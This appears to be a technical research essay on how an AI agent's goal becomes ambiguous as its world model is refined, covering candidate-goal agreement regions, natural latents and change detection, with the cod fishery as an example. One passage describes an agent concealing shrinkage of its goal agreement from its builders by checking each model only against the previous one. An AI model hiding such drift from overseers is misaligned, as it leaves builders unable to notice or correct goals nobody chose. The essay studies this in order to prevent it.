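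Seven questions would be enough if each one split the remaining candidates in half. But cases that split 101 features evenly almost never occur naturally, so the agent would have to invent examples. People may have no opinion about an object that has 50 features of a rube and 51 of a blegg.

Now suppose the agent also gains $f$ new rivals for every random label. The number of rivals settles where gains and losses balance. Each label removes 1% of the rivals, so the balance is at $100f$ rivals, and the share of cases on which the candidates agree is about

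$$0.99^{100f} \approx e^{-f}.$$

With one new rival for every ten labels, agreement covers about 90% of cases. With one per label it covers 37%, and with two per label about 13%. These figures would be the same if each rival departed in some other small share of cases instead of 1%. Rivals that depart in only 0.1% of cases each shrink the agreement region by a tenth as much, but random labels take ten times as long to remove them, so ten times as many build up.

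An agent that asks only about cases where its candidates disagree does much better. Under the same assumptions, every answer removes at least one rival, so the agent can keep up as long as it gains fewer than one rival per answer. It may still need too many answers, because people respond slowly and a system that trains on a large new dataset could acquire thousands of features at once. Its builders would then have to keep most of these features off the list or group them into a few broader concepts.

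### Checking against the original training data

The agent can also conceal the shrinkage from its builders by checking each model only against the previous one. Exact refactoring is transitive, meaning that if a second goal matches the first wherever the first applies, and a third matches the second in the same way, the third matches the first. Armstrong points out that *natural* refactoring need not be transitive.

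An agent that learns to see shape only after leaving the training room can miss that "cube" fitted its goal as well as "red" did, because each update to its world model, taken by itself, leaves only one natural way to extend the goal. If the agent learns to see ten new features one after another, it has a single candidate at every step, and its agreement region never seems to shrink. A direct comparison with the training room would show 11 features that matched the goal, and these disagree in about 10% of cases. The agent acts in all those cases on an interpretation of its goal that nobody chose. With 100 new features, it does so in 63% of cases.

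Small errors can also build up, because a natural refactoring only has to match the old reward approximately. If each goal differs from the previous one by up to 0.1, every check passes at a tolerance of 0.1, but after ten refactorings the goal can differ from the original by 1.

Direct comparison requires detailed records. If the builders recorded each training object only as "red" or "blue", the agent can't find out whether all the red ones were cubes. Photographs would show that, but not whether an object contained palladium. When the records don't show whether a new feature always coincided with the old one in training, the cautious assumption is that it did, which adds a rival interpretation of the goal. The comparison should also include answers people gave after training, since they are evidence about the goal, but exclude the agent's own extrapolations.

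### Concepts that survive changes of model

These calculations count every matched feature as a serious rival, but some concepts may be much more likely than others to survive a change of model. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for concepts that any good model of the same data must be able to express.

They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains the connection between the parts with *latent variables*, which are quantities the agent infers but doesn't observe. Alice's latent variable $\Lambda$ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

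- **Mediation:** once Alice knows $\Lambda$, neither part gives her any further information about the other, so $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
- **Redundancy:** she can work out $\Lambda$ from either part alone, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately natural. Two well-separated chunks of the gas give almost the same estimate of temperature, and someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing more about one chunk from the exact motions in the other.

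Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable $\Lambda$ is natural, Bob can calculate it from any latent variables of his own that also satisfy mediation. Each of the two parts of the world contains the information in $\Lambda$. In Bob's model, information that the two parts share has to pass through his latent variables, so they must contain the information in $\Lambda$ too.

They also prove the converse. If Alice's variable satisfies mediation and she wants a guarantee that Bob can always calculate it, the variable must be natural. Bob could choose either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent variable, so he must be able to calculate Alice's variable from either one.

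If Alice is the old world model and Bob the new one, the theorem gives conditions under which an old concept carries over. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use it to check whether their concepts are likely to carry over to future theories.

In de Blanc's corridor example, one concept carried over. The agent's sensors show whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. When the corridor grew from four cells to five, the right end kept its meaning, but the second cell, which the sensors could not distinguish from the third, had no clear counterpart.

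#### Approximate guarantees

The conditions rarely hold exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell prove a version with errors. If $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ measure how far mediation and redundancy fail, in bits, then Bob's remaining uncertainty about Alice's variable is at most

$$\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

In their example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Unless the coin is nearly fair, both batches almost always have the same majority, heads or tails. On average, seeing one batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first batch, compared with 1 bit for someone with no information.

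#### What this does for the agreement region

A natural latent variable helps an old candidate goal survive refinement of the world model, but it doesn't rule out new candidates. "Keep the room at 20 degrees" may still make sense after a revolution in physics, but "keep the thermometer at 20 degrees" fits the training data just as well. However, any two natural latent variables for the same two parts of the world contain the same information. If builders knew that their goal concerned such a variable, they could discard the rival goals that don't concern one.

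This could enlarge the region considerably. Suppose each object in the factory belongs to one of two kinds and has ten features, each of which independently departs from the object's kind in 1% of cases. All ten features match the kind in about 90% of cases. But if the agent splits the features into two groups of five and takes the majority in each, the two majorities differ in only about 2 cases in 100,000. An object's kind is therefore very nearly a natural latent variable over the two groups, and an agent with a goal about kinds could act almost always.

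It is hard to know whether the goal is about kinds. If the factory needs palladium, a rube that contains vanadium is worthless, however many other features it shares with ordinary rubes. Many human goals may not fit the conditions. Happiness would be a natural latent variable over someone's face and words only if each alone revealed it, but people sometimes smile out of politeness.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that minds tend to converge on the same concepts. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have likely meanings in mind, and engineers can often merge separately trained neural networks. This evidence is encouraging, but those networks learned largely from photographs and text that people made, which may be why they are similar. A system that learned mainly from unfamiliar instruments, or at a scale people can't perceive, might divide up the world differently.

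#### Noise and small changes in prediction

A small amount of noise can destroy an exact natural latent variable. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) gives the example of a random bit and a copy of it. Two people who each see one of them share a full bit. If someone replaces the copy with a fresh random bit 1% of the time, the two people still share 0.955 bits on average, but nothing informative remains that both can work out with certainty. Red eggs have the same effect in the factory, because colour and shape no longer always determine the same kind.

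*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) calculates how close to natural a concept can be when the two views follow a joint bell-shaped distribution. If the views are almost identical, any concept that explains all their agreement contains about half a bit that neither view reveals alone. A concept that leaves some agreement unexplained can keep both the unexplained agreement and the unrevealed information down to about a fifth of a bit, but no lower.

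The missing half-bit is small, and few goals would depend on it. For a nearly fair coin, it is the difference between knowing the bias to within about 1.6 percentage points, from one batch of 1,000 tosses, and knowing it to within about 1.1, from two batches.

The requirement that both models make the same predictions is a bigger obstacle, because a refined model usually makes different, better predictions than the old one. Wentworth and Lorell need the predictions to match only for the two chosen parts of the world, but even a small mismatch there can matter. In a 2024 post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, they imagine a channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise, and each gives the other's view a probability of $2^{-50}$. Although about 50 bits of evidence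 would convert either agent to the other's view, the first agent's natural latent variable is the whole million-bit message and the second agent's is empty.

Wentworth and Lorell found a partial fix, which builds the latent variable by randomly resampling each part of the world given the others. The two agents' variables still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the channel. The result generalizes, though its bound weakens as the number of variables grows.

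One reader of the post doubted that this sensitivity was a flaw, because a short paper with a decisive experiment can change how researchers divide up their whole subject. If that reader is right, some refinements should overturn old concepts, and a goal that uses those concepts becomes ambiguous even if the agent has made no mistake.

An agent with several possible world models could look for concepts that hold in all of them. *A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) considers a weighted mixture of models. If a latent variable stays approximately natural when the weights change, it is approximately natural in every model in the mixture. For example, "market conditions" might explain how share prices move together in a weighted average of several forecasting models. If one model returns random prices, the concept will fail once that model has enough weight. But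 the test covers only models the agent already has, and a future refinement may not be among them.

Other approaches replace the assumption of matching predictions with another assumption about what the agents share. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* restates the theorem in terms of the shortest programs that reproduce the data, so the two agents need the same data but not the same probabilities. Condensation, a theory by Sam Eisenstat that *Condensation and Relevance* compares with natural latents, also assumes that a few given variables, such as instrument readings, correspond between the agents. To apply this to a goal, the builders would have to choose those variables, and their choice could determine which interpretation survives.

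### Learning when the world itself changes

So far the departure rate of 1% has been fixed and known. In practice the agent has to estimate it, and it may change without warning. Kummerfeld and Danks examine changes that come from something a model leaves out. A model that links a light switch to the lights works until the power fails. Its owner could add the power supply, the wiring and the bulb to the model, but could not add everything that might matter.

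They show that a learner can't be ideal for both a stable world and a changing one. An estimation method is *consistent* if, in a stable world, enough data makes its answer as accurate as anyone likes. It is *diligent* if, after a change, some fixed amount of new data gives it a chance of finding the new answer, however much old data it has seen.

The average of all past measurements is consistent but not diligent. Suppose a quantity averages 0 for a million measurements and then averages 1. After 100 new measurements, the overall average is about 0.0001, and it takes a million new measurements to reach 0.5. The average of the last 100 measurements is diligent, because 100 measurements after a change it contains only new data. But it never becomes more precise than 100 measurements allow, however long the quantity stays the same.

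Kummerfeld and Danks prove that no statistical estimator can have both properties, except in special cases where new data can prove that a change has occurred. Outside those cases, the old world could have produced any short run of strange results by chance. A consistent estimator given enough old data will therefore dismiss such a run, whatever length is specified in advance.

An agent that monitors whether its features still match should probably give up consistency. A false alarm makes it ask an unnecessary question or miss an opportunity, while a missed change can lead it to act on the wrong goal. Suppose two features normally differ in 1% of cases, and the agent raises an alarm if they differ in at least five of a batch of 100. It will raise a false alarm in about one batch in 300. If the rate jumps to 10%, it has a 98% chance of noticing in the next 100 cases. If it instead tracked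 the overall rate across a million past cases, those 100 cases would raise that rate only from 1% to about 1.001%.

The agent can use recent data to estimate how the world works, but it should keep all the labels that define its goal unless it has evidence that people's goals have changed. If it kept only the last 100 labels, candidate interpretations that older labels had eliminated would return, and the agreement region would shrink for no good reason.

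An agent that detects a change can either re-estimate the old model from recent data or add the factor that caused the change. Kummerfeld and Danks note that the expanded model holds both before and after the change, but needs data on a factor nobody had recorded. The expanded model also gives the agent a new feature, which may be a new rival interpretation of the goal.

#### The cod fishery

Kummerfeld and Danks describe a case in which two measures of the same thing diverged. Canadian fishery scientists estimated the stock of cod from how much fishermen caught for a given effort, assuming the two stayed proportional. The estimates were accurate from 1962 to 1974. Then fishermen acquired new technology and learned more about the area, while the remaining cod gathered in dense pockets, so the catch for a given effort no longer fell in proportion to the stock.

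Two scientific surveys in this period indicated far fewer fish. The scientists didn't know how to reconcile the figures, so they averaged them, and the result was still much too high. Officials set catch limits from such estimates, and the fishery collapsed in 1992. By 2013, the cod population was less than 1% of its original size.

A rule requiring the two measures to agree would have revealed the problem that averaging hid. But it would have helped the cod only if it had a suitable default for when they disagreed, since keeping the previous year's catch limit would also have been disastrous.

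Changes can also go unnoticed when many experts are studying the data. The US economy became much less volatile in the mid-1980s, but economists took over a decade to detect the change, which they now call the Great Moderation.

#### Measurements across several models

Both cases follow a relationship through time, but neither follows an agent's goal through a series of world models. The experiments on artificial agents and classifiers mostly test one change at a time. Armstrong and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun, de Blanc lengthened a corridor by one cell, and Ginsberg and colleagues compared familiar data with data from other hospitals. Daniels and colleagues tested five rates of conflict, but they set the rates themselves and used only two concepts. None of these experiments measured how many rival interpretations a typical refinement adds, or how many of them people could rule out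 before the next refinement.
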